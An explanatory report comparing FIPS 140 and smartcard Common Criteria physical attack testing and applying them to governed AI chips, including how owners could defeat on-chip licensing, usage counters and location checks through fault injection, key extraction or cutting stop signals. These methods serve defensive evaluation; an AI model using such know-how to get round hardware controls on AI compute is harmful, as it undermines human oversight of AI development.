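# Physical attack testing in FIPS 140 laboratories and smartcard laboratories, and what it means for governed AI chips

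## Two ways to test whether hardware resists physical attack

Physical attack testing examines whether hardware keeps its secrets and keeps working as designed when someone physically attacks it. Two kinds of accredited laboratory do this testing for government certification schemes, and their methods differ. In a laboratory that tests encryption equipment for the US and Canadian governments, a tester may pry at the epoxy coating over a circuit with a hand tool and record whether the coating holds. In a laboratory that evaluates smartcards, the small chips in bank cards and passports, an evaluator may dissolve a chip's package, expose the metal wiring and touch a needle to a single wire to read its data.

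Both laboratories can report a pass, but their tests differ, and the difference matters most for hardware whose owner wants its protections to fail. A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor for training and running AI models) with built-in functions that report on or limit its use. Those functions must keep working even if the owner wants to remove them, and the owner can work on the chip in private for as long as they like. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes this threat as qualitatively different from the one facing software controls, because the adversary physically holds the device. A coating that withstands a hand tool will slow down a curious technician, but passing that test is not evidence that it would stop an owner with access to the microscopes and probes that chip makers use to find manufacturing defects.

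### Conformance tests and vulnerability tests

A conformance test checks whether a product meets a written requirement by a prescribed method. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, assumes that the verdict is pass, fail or sometimes "indeterminate", if information is missing or the equipment behaves unexpectedly. A pass means that the product met the listed requirements when the laboratory examined it. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions should reach the same verdict, which makes results easy to compare and gives designers a known target. However, a product can pass and still be vulnerable to an attack that the standards committee did not foresee or chose to leave out.

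NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Under this document, the US government's standard for encryption equipment, usually called FIPS 140-3, the operator of the equipment is responsible for judging whether the protection is good enough and for accepting the remaining risk. That arrangement suits an agency guarding its own files but not a governed AI chip, because the chip's operator may be the party that the hardware should restrain.

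In a vulnerability test, evaluators study the design, look for a way to defeat the product and try it. ETSI notes that a fixed test can rarely show whether something is "secure", because that depends on the attacker and on where the product is used. Smartcard laboratories work under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. To address this problem, the framework sets the attacker's strength in advance. It measures that strength as attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment that an attack needs.

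A pass then means that the evaluators found no successful attack within the reach of the specified attacker. They may well have found attacks that worked but were beyond that attacker's reach. Lomne (2016), in *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard*, a tutorial from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states that for security chips at the highest level, every attack the evaluators try must either fail or score above a set threshold. Evaluators also need not look far beyond that threshold. The Swedish certification body FMV explains that evaluators record vulnerabilities just out of the specified attacker's reach as "residual", and that the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more categories higher.

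The two kinds of test overlap in practice. Lomne points out that five of the six classes of requirement in a Common Criteria evaluation check the product's conformity, and only one, vulnerability assessment, checks its security. Some Common Criteria evaluations lean further toward conformance than smartcard work does. A summary of ISO's 2022 guidance on Common Criteria, by the standards distributor iTeh Standards, lists two main approaches, "attack-based and specification-based". Common Criteria certification is therefore not proof that anyone seriously tried to break the product.

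### The classes of physical attack

A side-channel attack recovers secrets from a chip's power use, electromagnetic emission or timing, and leaves the chip intact. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current depending on the data it is processing. The attacker has it encrypt thousands of known messages and records the current each time. For every possible value of a small piece of the key, the attacker then calculates the current that value would have produced. The correct value fits the recordings best, and the attacker moves on to the next piece. In a worked example from Lomne, the attacker recovers the key of an encryption circuit without countermeasures by making 10,000 recordings in three hours and analyzing them for about ten minutes.

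Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage pulse or laser, to cause an error that an attacker can use. A well-timed disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction or read a wrong value from memory. If it skips the instruction that compares passwords, the chip accepts any password. Faults also help attackers recover keys, because the difference between a correct and a faulty encryption result reveals information about the key. For governed AI chips, Ansari describes voltage pulses that corrupt the check of an operating licence or the counter that tracks how much computation the owner may still perform.

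An invasive attack opens the chip's package and touches or alters its circuits. The attacker may read a signal with a probe, force it to a chosen value, or reconstruct part of the circuit from microscope images. A focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, can rewire the chip. A laser attack usually requires an open package too, but the light disturbs the circuit without contact, so it counts as fault injection.

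Attackers combine these methods. For example, disabling a chip's light sensor with an ion beam yields no secret on its own, but it lets the attacker use a laser next. Lomne calls such a step a partial attack.

Designers often have good reasons to exclude some attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026), a defence against attacks that flip bits in AI hardware, covers fault injection by software or by disturbance. It excludes microprobing, on the ground that microprobing defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally. That exclusion is sensible for a cloud operator protecting its own machines, but it would leave a governed AI chip open to microprobing by its owner.

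### Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

Tamper evidence is a lasting sign that someone has interfered with an object. On electronic equipment, this is usually a broken seal over a screw or seam. Tamper resistance makes interference slow and difficult. In hardware, hard coatings and strong enclosures do this. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to detected intrusion. For example, an encryption module can erase its keys, which engineers call zeroisation.

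How useful each of these is depends on who holds the object. An owner can learn of an intruder from a broken seal, but an owner who breaks the seal on their own chip has no reason to report it. Tamper evidence can still work if an outsider inspects the hardware. Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the standard when states attack their own chips, using International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as the model. The argument depends on inspectors getting access to the chips, or on records that would reveal a missing one.

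Tamper response works without an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a "tamper-proof" AI chip as a tamper-evident chip with enforcement built in, such as an enclosure that, when broken, destroys the chip. Erasing the keys is enough to protect the data in an encryption module, but destruction matters for an accelerator because a rule-breaking owner would want one that lost its keys and kept computing without restrictions.

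### Who runs each scheme, and where it came from

FIPS 140 began because federal agencies needed a way to compare encryption equipment from different vendors when buying it. A working group of government and industry produced the first version, FIPS 140-1, in 1994. According to NIST, the group chose four security levels to suit data from routine administrative records to information that protects lives, and locations from guarded facilities to completely unprotected ones. FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001. A review five years later produced no agreement on a successor until the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 was revised in 2012. NIST based FIPS 140-3 on that revision in 2019. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list, which agencies should not use when deciding what to buy.

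NIST sets the FIPS 140 standard. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issues the certificates. The vendor hires a FIPS laboratory, a private company accredited to test for the CMVP, and the laboratory submits its report to the CMVP for review. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) also provides for cost-recovery fees paid to the CMVP.

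Lomne traces the Common Criteria to three earlier standards: the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", a Canadian standard, and ITSEC, which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK developed in the early 1990s. The Common Criteria cover all kinds of IT products, but the branch that emphasizes attack testing developed around European bank and identity cards. A bank or passport office cannot watch what happens to a card after issuing it to a member of the public, and anyone who extracts the keys may be able to clone it. In this respect, a governed AI chip is more like a smartcard than a guarded encryption module.

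Chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers formed a group to agree on how to evaluate smartcards. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a presentation on the group's behalf, Merle explains that the group wanted its own rating table because researchers attacked smartcards intensively, the techniques changed very quickly, and powerful attacks were not necessarily expensive.

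The international partners in the Common Criteria maintain the general standard. A smartcard laboratory is a Common Criteria laboratory licensed to evaluate smartcards and similar chips. It examines the product and writes a technical report. A certification body supervises the evaluation, checks the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. The developer pays the laboratory for its time and, in some countries, also pays the certification body. Lomne notes that France treated certification as a free public service. Under both schemes, the company that wants the certificate pays the laboratory that tests its product, and the main safeguard is official review of the laboratory's work.

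The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EUCC, which now gives these evaluations a common legal basis in the European Union. The regulation bars vendors from assessing their own products and normally limits a certificate to five years. A product's resistance can fade sooner. ETSI warns that attackers refine and share their methods, so a product that withstood attackers with high attack potential at its release may later withstand only those with basic potential. In a later amendment, the European Commission recognised that new threats can require a fresh assessment of an unchanged product, and that the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails.

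### Assurance levels are not attack resistance

Common Criteria certificates list two ratings that buyers easily confuse. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, ranks the rigour and depth of the whole evaluation, including design documents, development practices and functional tests. The AVA_VAN level, from 1 to 5, covers only vulnerability analysis and indicates how strong an attacker the product should withstand. The highest level, AVA_VAN.5, requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential.

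Each EAL includes a minimum AVA_VAN level. The table combines the definitions in Common Criteria (2022) with the two assurance levels used in EU certificates.

| EAL | Official description | AVA_VAN level included | Attack potential resisted | EUCC assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | 1 | Basic | Substantial |
| 2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic | Substantial |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic | Substantial |
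| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate | High |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | High | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High | High |

An ordinary EAL4 product qualifies for the EU's "high" assurance level, although its evaluators considered only attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential, two steps below high attack potential. EAL4 is a likely choice for hardware already in production, since Common Criteria describes it as the highest level likely to be economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line.

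Developers can raise a single component above the minimum for the EAL, and they mark the result with a plus sign. Lomne gives EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 as a usual level for smartcards. Such a card must resist stronger attackers than a plain EAL5 product, which needs only AVA_VAN.4. However, the plus sign does not indicate which component was raised or by how much, so products certified at EAL4+ can differ in attack resistance. Trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers, typically reach EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4. Another common addition covers how the developer handles reports of flaws and leaves AVA_VAN at 3.

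The two scales are partly linked, because evaluators attack more effectively when they understand the design. According to ETSI, evaluators see a selected part of the implementation, such as source code or circuit descriptions, at AVA_VAN.3, and all of it from AVA_VAN.4. But a sponsor can ask for strong attack testing without paying for the formal design work of EAL6. For example, the EU's rules for digital identity wallets, which Lexaris reproduces, combine an EAL4 evaluation with a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 for the hardware that protects a wallet's keys.

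Both numbers apply only to the target of evaluation, which is the exact product or part of a product that the certificate covers. The European Commission requires each certificate or its accompanying report to specify whether the whole product or only part of it is certified. It also requires the EUCC label to display the AVA_VAN level, so a buyer in the EU does not have to infer attack resistance from the EAL.

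## What a governed AI chip must withstand

A certificate covers a defined product and a defined attacker. In a Common Criteria evaluation, a document called the security target defines both before testing starts. It lists the assets (whatever the product has to protect) and the threats to them. If it omits the counter that measures a chip's use, evaluators can test the chip's encryption keys thoroughly and never test the counter, which an owner would attack first.

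### What the chip protects

Ansari judges that on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing still need research, so any list of assets has to come from proposed designs. Most of these designs depend on an identity key, a key that verifies firmware, a record of permitted use, and the logic that acts on that record.

The identity key is a private cryptographic key, which should be different on every chip. The chip signs messages with it so that outsiders can check which chip sent them. An owner who copies the key can produce the same signatures on any computer. In one kind of location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the sender is at most 150 kilometres away. An owner with a copied key can ship the chip abroad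 and leave a cheap computer near the server to answer in its place.

When a chip starts, it uses a stored key to check that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software built into the device. The stored key is public, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and instead tries to replace it or make the chip skip the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method, in which the attacker changes the firmware and then times a voltage pulse so that an unprotected chip wrongly accepts the signature. The manufacturer keeps the matching private key. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware for every chip, and no physical test of the chip would reveal that weakness.

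Usage counters and licences record how much computation the owner may still perform. In a design by Petrie that Ansari summarises, small security blocks hold an allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. The owner could exceed this allowance without reading it, by freezing it, restoring an earlier value or reusing an old licence.

Finally, some circuit has to stop or slow the chip when the allowance runs out. If the owner cuts the wire that carries the stop signal, the keys stay secret and the counter stays accurate, but the chip runs without limits. Petrie's design counters this by spreading 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each of which independently controls logic that the chip needs to function. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for both cryptography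 that resists side-channel attacks and detectors for voltage pulses.

An evaluation that looks only for leaked secrets would therefore miss some of the most direct attacks on a governed AI chip.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker is the chip's lawful owner, who has unlimited time in private, controls the chip's power supply and temperature, and can buy more chips to practise on. A smuggler's customer has the same advantages. The owner may also have help from a state laboratory with equipment for analysing failed chips.

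Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly use logical attacks, such as modifying firmware where the start-up check is weak, or disguising their workloads. Ansari considers these attacks manageable with current techniques. Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive countries can also use selective physical attacks, including fault injection and side-channel analysis with commercially available tools. Nation states can carry out the full range of invasive attacks.

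Ansari argues that protection for the first two tiers only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. The tamper-evidence standard applies to states. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a greater danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design, manufacturing or packaging, which would affect an entire production run. Testing a few finished chips is a poor way to find a backdoor, particularly if the attacker altered only some of the batch.

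The tiers help evaluators decide how strong an attacker to imitate, but they describe who can develop an attack, and other people may be able to use it afterwards. A well-funded laboratory might spend months finding the right timing for a voltage pulse and then sell a small circuit board that delivers it automatically. A commercial owner with no expertise could then carry out a second-tier attack. Evaluators should therefore assume that attackers share what they learn, unless the attack needs scarce equipment each time it is used.

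### Whether the owner minds being caught

The most detailed public design for a governed AI chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne wrote their report on it for ARIA, a British government research funder. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors whether the accelerator follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering.

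The flexHEG threat model separates covert adversaries, who want to cheat without anyone noticing, from overt adversaries, who will openly break the hardware if that removes its restrictions. The enclosure must do more against overt adversaries. If a developer only wants to prove what its chips did in the past, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because a developer who tampered with many devices could not hide it. But tamper evidence would not stop a developer who had promised to obey a future limit from breaking the promise, accepting the blame and continuing to compute. To prevent that, the enclosure needs a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

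Tamper evidence works best against tampering on a large scale. If an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 60 at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, assuming they always recognise one. If the owner has altered a single chip, the chance falls to 0.6%. Inspectors can therefore rely on sampling if a violation requires hundreds of altered chips, but not if it requires only one.

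Petrie and Aarne also set different standards for different attacks. They want the system to be secure against attacks that leave the device intact, because an owner can repeat those at scale. For invasive attacks, they ask for resistance, backed by tamper evidence or tamper response. A test report should separate the results for the two kinds of attack.

Tamper response also produces false alarms. If one device in a thousand triggers wrongly each year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators loses 100 of them annually. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms and minimal harm to reliability among their design goals. These goals conflict with security, because a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also destroys more chips that nobody attacked.

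### The first chip and the ten-thousandth

Breaking the first chip of a given model usually costs far more than breaking the next, because the attacker has to study the design, find a weakness and ruin some samples. The total cost of breaking N chips is F + N × m, where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack and m is the cost of carrying it out on each chip. The average cost per chip is F/N + m, which approaches m as N grows.

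For illustration, the following table uses invented figures for an owner who has 10,000 chips and would gain $5,000 per chip by escaping the rules.

| Attack | First break (F) | Each chip (m) | Total for 10,000 chips | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow invasive extraction of a key unique to each chip | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $202,000,000 | $20,200 |
| The same extraction, but all chips share the secret | $2,000,000 | $10 | $2,100,000 | $210 |
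| A repeatable voltage pulse, with a unique key in each chip | $200,000 | $100 | $1,200,000 | $120 |

In the first row, the attack always loses money. Even if the first break were free, each chip would cost $20,000 to attack and return $5,000. If each chip takes a week and the owner has ten workstations, the work takes 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If the attack ruins one chip in five and a chip costs $30,000, the losses add $7,500 to the cost of each chip that the owner frees.

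The shared secret removes these obstacles because the owner does the same laboratory work only once and then copies the result by software. The owner recovers the cost of the attack after about 400 chips. Even if the first break cost ten times as much, the average would rise to only $2,010 per chip, still well below what the owner gains, so making the first attack difficult does little to protect a shared secret.

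Unique keys do not solve the problem on their own. The voltage pulse in the third row makes each chip skip a check without extracting a key, and the owner can repeat it quickly. The attack pays for itself after 41 chips.

The calculation depends on what the owner stands to gain. A state that valued each unrestricted chip at $50,000 would find even the slow extraction worthwhile, and only time and the risk of detection would hold it back. The calculation also depends on the rule being enforced. Freeing one chip would hardly weaken a limit on training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but it could matter a great deal if a few chips can run a dangerous model. Whoever checks the chips' signatures also has to notice duplicates, because otherwise the owner could use a key from one chip to sign for many others.

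### Heat, fast links and the choice of boundary

Physical protections are meant to stop attackers outside a boundary from reaching what is inside. A designer can protect an encryption module by wrapping its circuit board in a fine wire mesh, sealing it in resin and having the module erase its keys if anyone cuts a wire. It is much harder to protect an AI accelerator this way.

The first difficulty is heat. An Nvidia B200 accelerator can draw up to 1,200 watts, nearly all of which leaves as heat through a small surface. The temperature difference across a layer equals the power passing through it multiplied by its thermal resistance. A protective layer with a resistance of 0.01 degrees per watt would make a 5-watt encryption module only 0.05 degrees hotter, but it would make a B200 at full power 12 degrees hotter. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that works with air and liquid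 cooling and adds little thermal resistance. In liquid cooling, coolant flows through a metal plate pressed against the chip. The plate has to come off for some repairs, and if the enclosure covers it, the coolant pipes have to pass through the enclosure wall.

The accelerator also exchanges huge amounts of data with its memory, other accelerators and the network. The memory consists of stacks of chips beside the processor in the same package, so an owner usually has to open the package to probe the wires between them. The links to other accelerators and to the network leave the package, so an owner can reach them more easily. Encryption can protect the data on those links, but Petrie and Aarne also ask for little loss of speed. They roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong support from leadership.

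A designer can draw the boundary at several sizes.

| Boundary | What is inside | What the owner can still reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit block | Keys, counters and checking logic | Wires from the block to the rest of the chip, after opening the package | The chip must stop working if someone cuts the block off |
| Package | Processor and stacked memory | Power supply and external links | The cooling plate needs close contact |
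| Board | Package and voltage regulators | Cables and connectors | Several hot components share one enclosure |
| Tray | A few accelerators, host processors and network cards | Network, power and coolant connections | Technicians need to open it for repairs |
| Rack | Dozens of accelerators and the links between them | Connections to the building | One false alarm could disable everything inside |

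A small boundary leaves less surface to defend but gives the owner more control over what surrounds it. If the boundary is the chip package, the voltage regulators are outside it, and the owner can use them to measure power or inject pulses. A boundary around the board puts the regulators out of easy reach. Designers can also combine boundaries, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that chip-level protection may still need a larger enclosure to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

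The boundary also affects how soon protected chips could arrive. Petrie and Aarne prefer to build the guarantee processor into the main chip because attackers find it harder to alter signals that never leave the chip. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting a separate device, such as a modified network card, would be faster, but an owner may be able to disconnect it more easily.

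A certificate can therefore mislead its readers. A laboratory could test the retrofitted device alone and correctly find that nobody can extract its keys, but the owner could still unplug the device and run the accelerator without it. To rule this out, the target of evaluation has to include the connection between the device and the accelerator, and the evaluators have to check that the accelerator stops when someone breaks that connection.

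### What current accelerators claim

Current AI accelerators have some of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, high-end chips such as the H100 already have some form of signed firmware and secure boot. The H100 also has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. Its designers meant these for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering a hostile owner's use.

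Some accelerators also offer confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a customer's work on a rented machine so that other customers and the cloud company's own software cannot read it. The feature also produces a signed statement of what software is running. The customer wants the protection to work, and the cloud company has a business reason not to attack its own machines with laboratory equipment.

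That threat model leaves out the attacker who matters most for a governed AI chip. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose members include Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated physical attacks that defeated confidential-computing features in data centre hardware. Those attacks were largely outside what the vendors had promised to prevent, so the vendors could say their products worked as specified.

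An evaluation based on the same threat model would have the same gap. If a vendor's security target assumes that the machine sits in a trusted building, the laboratory has no reason to test attacks by the building's owner. A buyer should therefore read the assumptions in a security target as closely as the list of threats.

### What US law requires

US export rules control who may receive advanced AI chips. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and cannot presume approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Ansari points out that these controls assume diversion can be detected after a sale but provide no way to detect it. Diversion does happen. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators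 on December 3, 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with the company's chips.

The main proposal to close this gap is the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced that May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, but the bill has not become law. On November 10, 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed it among three chip measures that could be added to the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on December 3 that Congress was still considering such bills. An advocate told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was up to 65%.

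Huizenga also offered a version of the text in June 2026, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data centre chips sent abroad, to show whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a periodic audit, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, a location check over the network, or another method the department finds convincing.

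These requirements are much weaker than those a governed AI chip would need to meet. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Its requirements do not cover chips in the United States, and it prescribes no physical attack test. An exporter could comply through audits alone, without changing the chip.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can remove evidence of tampering before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it applies to any scheme that relies on tamper evidence, including the sampling calculation above.

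Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, one part of the U.S. House amendment would require the department to assess how vulnerable possible improvements are to tampering. The department would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips or bypassing the protections "at-scale". That estimate depends on the cost of attacking each additional chip, which a pass-or-fail conformance test cannot measure.

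Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, though they put nothing in writing. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This would give owners a direct reason to attack the check, and the current proposals for location tracking would not establish whether it could withstand such attacks.

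### Six questions to ask about any test

1. **Which secret or function did the test cover?** A result for the identity key says nothing about the usage counter or the circuit that stops the chip.
2. **Which attacker did the evaluators imitate?** The answer should include the owner's private access, time, spare chips and possible help from a state laboratory.
3. **Where was the boundary?** It should enclose everything that the owner could disconnect, replace or manipulate to escape the rules.
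4. **What does the first break cost?** A useful answer gives time, skill, equipment and the number of ruined samples, even if the evaluators ran out of time before they succeeded.
5. **What does each further chip cost?** The evaluators should state whether one success reveals a shared secret or produces a tool that other owners can use.
6. **Does the tampering show?** If it does, the answer should specify who would inspect the chip, how soon, and whether the owner could keep using it in the meantime.

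## How a FIPS laboratory tests physical security

The vendor defines the module and claims a security level, and the FIPS laboratory then applies the written tests for that level. The vendor's two choices determine much of what the result can mean.

### The boundary and the form of the module

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption inside a defined boundary. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) lets the vendor draw that boundary. The module may be a complete product, such as a network appliance, or one component of it. Vendors can also seek validation for a single block inside a larger chip, which the CMVP calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem.

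A smaller boundary leaves less to document and test. Lawlor (2025), presenting for the FIPS laboratory Lightship Security, recommends the "smallest usable boundary" to vendors who want to finish sooner. For a governed AI chip, such a boundary could leave out the circuit that stops the accelerator.

The physical requirements also depend on the module's form, or embodiment. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smartcard. A multi-chip embedded module is a group of connected chips inside a larger product that might not protect them, such as an encryption card in a server. A multi-chip standalone module is a whole device with its own protective case, such as an encrypting router.

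### From a written requirement to a certificate

The tests come from two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC 24759 breaks them into numbered assertions, which are sentences that must be true of the module. For each assertion, ISO/IEC 24759 also lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. For example, TE05.13.06 is the sixth test step under the thirteenth assertion in area 5, which covers software and firmware. Physical security is area 7.

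For a case with a removable cover, for example, the assertion might be that opening the cover always leaves visible damage. The vendor supplies drawings showing where each seal is, and the tester checks them against the module and then tries to get past the seals. The laboratory has to answer each test step without referring to its answer to another step. It records the physical tests in a physical test report, which stays confidential.

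If the module fails, the laboratory tells the vendor, who corrects the fault and resubmits the module. The certificate therefore does not show how many attempts the vendor needed. Once everything passes, the laboratory sends its submission to the CMVP, where reviewers from the US and Canadian governments read it and send back questions, usually technical. This continues until they have no more comments, and the CMVP then publishes the certificate. The reviewers work from the laboratory's account of the tests, so they could miss a weak attempt at lifting a seal if the laboratory documented it well.

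A change to the module invalidates the certificate unless a laboratory takes the change through revalidation, which does not always involve a new physical test. The manual has a separate route for changes to the enclosure. The CMVP also added guidance on reusing physical test evidence in September 2025, according to NIST's log of guidance changes, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. A buyer should therefore ask when the laboratory last tested the hardware and which version it tested.

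### How laboratories qualify

To gain accreditation, a laboratory needs at least two testers who have passed a written exam of about 100 questions. The exam's physical security section covers the forms a module can take and the requirements at each security level. Assessors visit the laboratory for two or three business days and may give it a sample module to test. Once accredited, the laboratory normally has to submit at least two reports a year, and its testers retake the exam every four years.

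These checks establish that the staff know the standard and follow the procedure. NIST does not list skill at attacking hardware among the exam topics. A laboratory could employ people with that skill, but accreditation is not evidence that it does.

The rules limit the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor pays for its own test. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped design or has a financial stake in. It also receives penalty points for poor submissions. It can receive five points if someone later finds a security flaw in a module it submitted, and the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation if it reaches 12 points within two years. A laboratory therefore risks its business by overlooking failures, but only failures to meet the written requirements.

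### What each level requires

A module receives a separate level for each area of the standard, including physical security. The table summarises the physical requirements in the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, on which FIPS 140-3 still relies.

| Level | Every hardware module | Single chip | Several chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective finish | Nothing more | An ordinary case or cover, if it is a standalone device |
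| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; no view of the inner parts | Tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Tamper-evident coating or enclosure, with seals or good locks on covers |
| 3 | Secrets erased when someone opens a cover; no probing through vents; protection against extreme temperature and voltage, or tests of their effects | Hard coating or strong enclosure | Hard coating, solid resin or strong enclosure |
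| 4 | Automatic protection against extreme temperature and voltage; protection against fault injection | Hard coating that resists removal | Envelope that detects intrusion and triggers erasure of secrets |

Level 1 asks for little more than competent manufacturing. Lawlor notes that hardware modules need physical testing from Level 2 upwards.

FIPS 140-3 is stricter than FIPS 140-2 in several respects. atsec (2024), which runs a FIPS laboratory, lists three changes to the general physical requirements. Seals at Levels 3 and 4 must be individually identifiable, for example by a serial number. A Level 3 module must either have environmental failure protection or pass environmental failure testing. A Level 4 module must have environmental failure protection and protection against induced faults.

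Environmental failure protection consists of sensors and circuits inside the module that shut it down or erase its secrets if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. In environmental failure testing, which needs no sensors, the laboratory heats and cools the module and varies its supply voltage to check that it fails without exposing secrets. The CMVP published new guidance on environmental testing on November 20, 2026, so laboratories may have handled earlier tests differently.

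### Seals, light and hard coatings

In some Level 2 tests, the tester simply shines a strong light at the module and looks through its vents and seams for anything that would reveal the design. The lamp that NIST suggests covers wavelengths from 400 to 750 nanometres, roughly the range the human eye can see. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light beyond about 1,100 nanometres, so engineers use infrared microscopes to look through the back of a chip at its circuits. A coating can pass the visible-light test and still be transparent to infrared light.

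Under the CMVP's guidance 7.3.A, the laboratory must look for "creative ways" to lift a seal and put it back without leaving a trace. A tester might soften the glue with a heat gun, freeze it with spray coolant or work a thin blade under one edge. The module fails if the tester can put the seal back with no damage visible to a person inspecting it.

The guidance also bars the tester from adding material to hide the damage, for example by painting over a scratch or filling a tear. The owner of a governed AI chip would not follow that rule, and could also order counterfeit labels from a printer. The serial numbers required at Level 3 help a little, but only if an inspector checks them against a record of the originals.

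Guidance 7.3.B covers hard coatings at Level 3. The tester uses moderate force to try to penetrate the coating, pry it off and bend the module. The coating passes if it keeps the tester away from the circuits, or if getting through it would very probably seriously damage the module. Since some resins soften in heat or become brittle in cold, the laboratory also tests hardness at the extremes of the vendor's specified temperature range. The CMVP took these temperature tests from SP 800-140, in which NIST modifies the ISO test requirements.

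The Level 3 coating test excludes drilling and grinding. This restriction would suit a module in an office, where an intruder has a few minutes and a drill would attract attention, but not hardware in its owner's private workshop. A rotary tool costs less than a hundred dollars, and a Level 3 certificate is no evidence that the coating would withstand one. The change log lists no revisions to the seal or coating guidance through November 20, 2026.

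### The tools

Most of the tools that NIST suggests for physical testing are small hand tools. The May 2025 edition of the manual lists craft knives, a magnifying glass, a rotary tool with bits for cutting, grinding and drilling, jeweller's screwdrivers, dental picks and mirrors, a razor saw, small pliers, a hammer, chisels, files, a heat gun and spray coolant. For electrical and environmental tests, it adds a multimeter, a variable power supply, an oscilloscope or logic analyser, and a temperature chamber. It also lists goggles and gloves for chemical testing.

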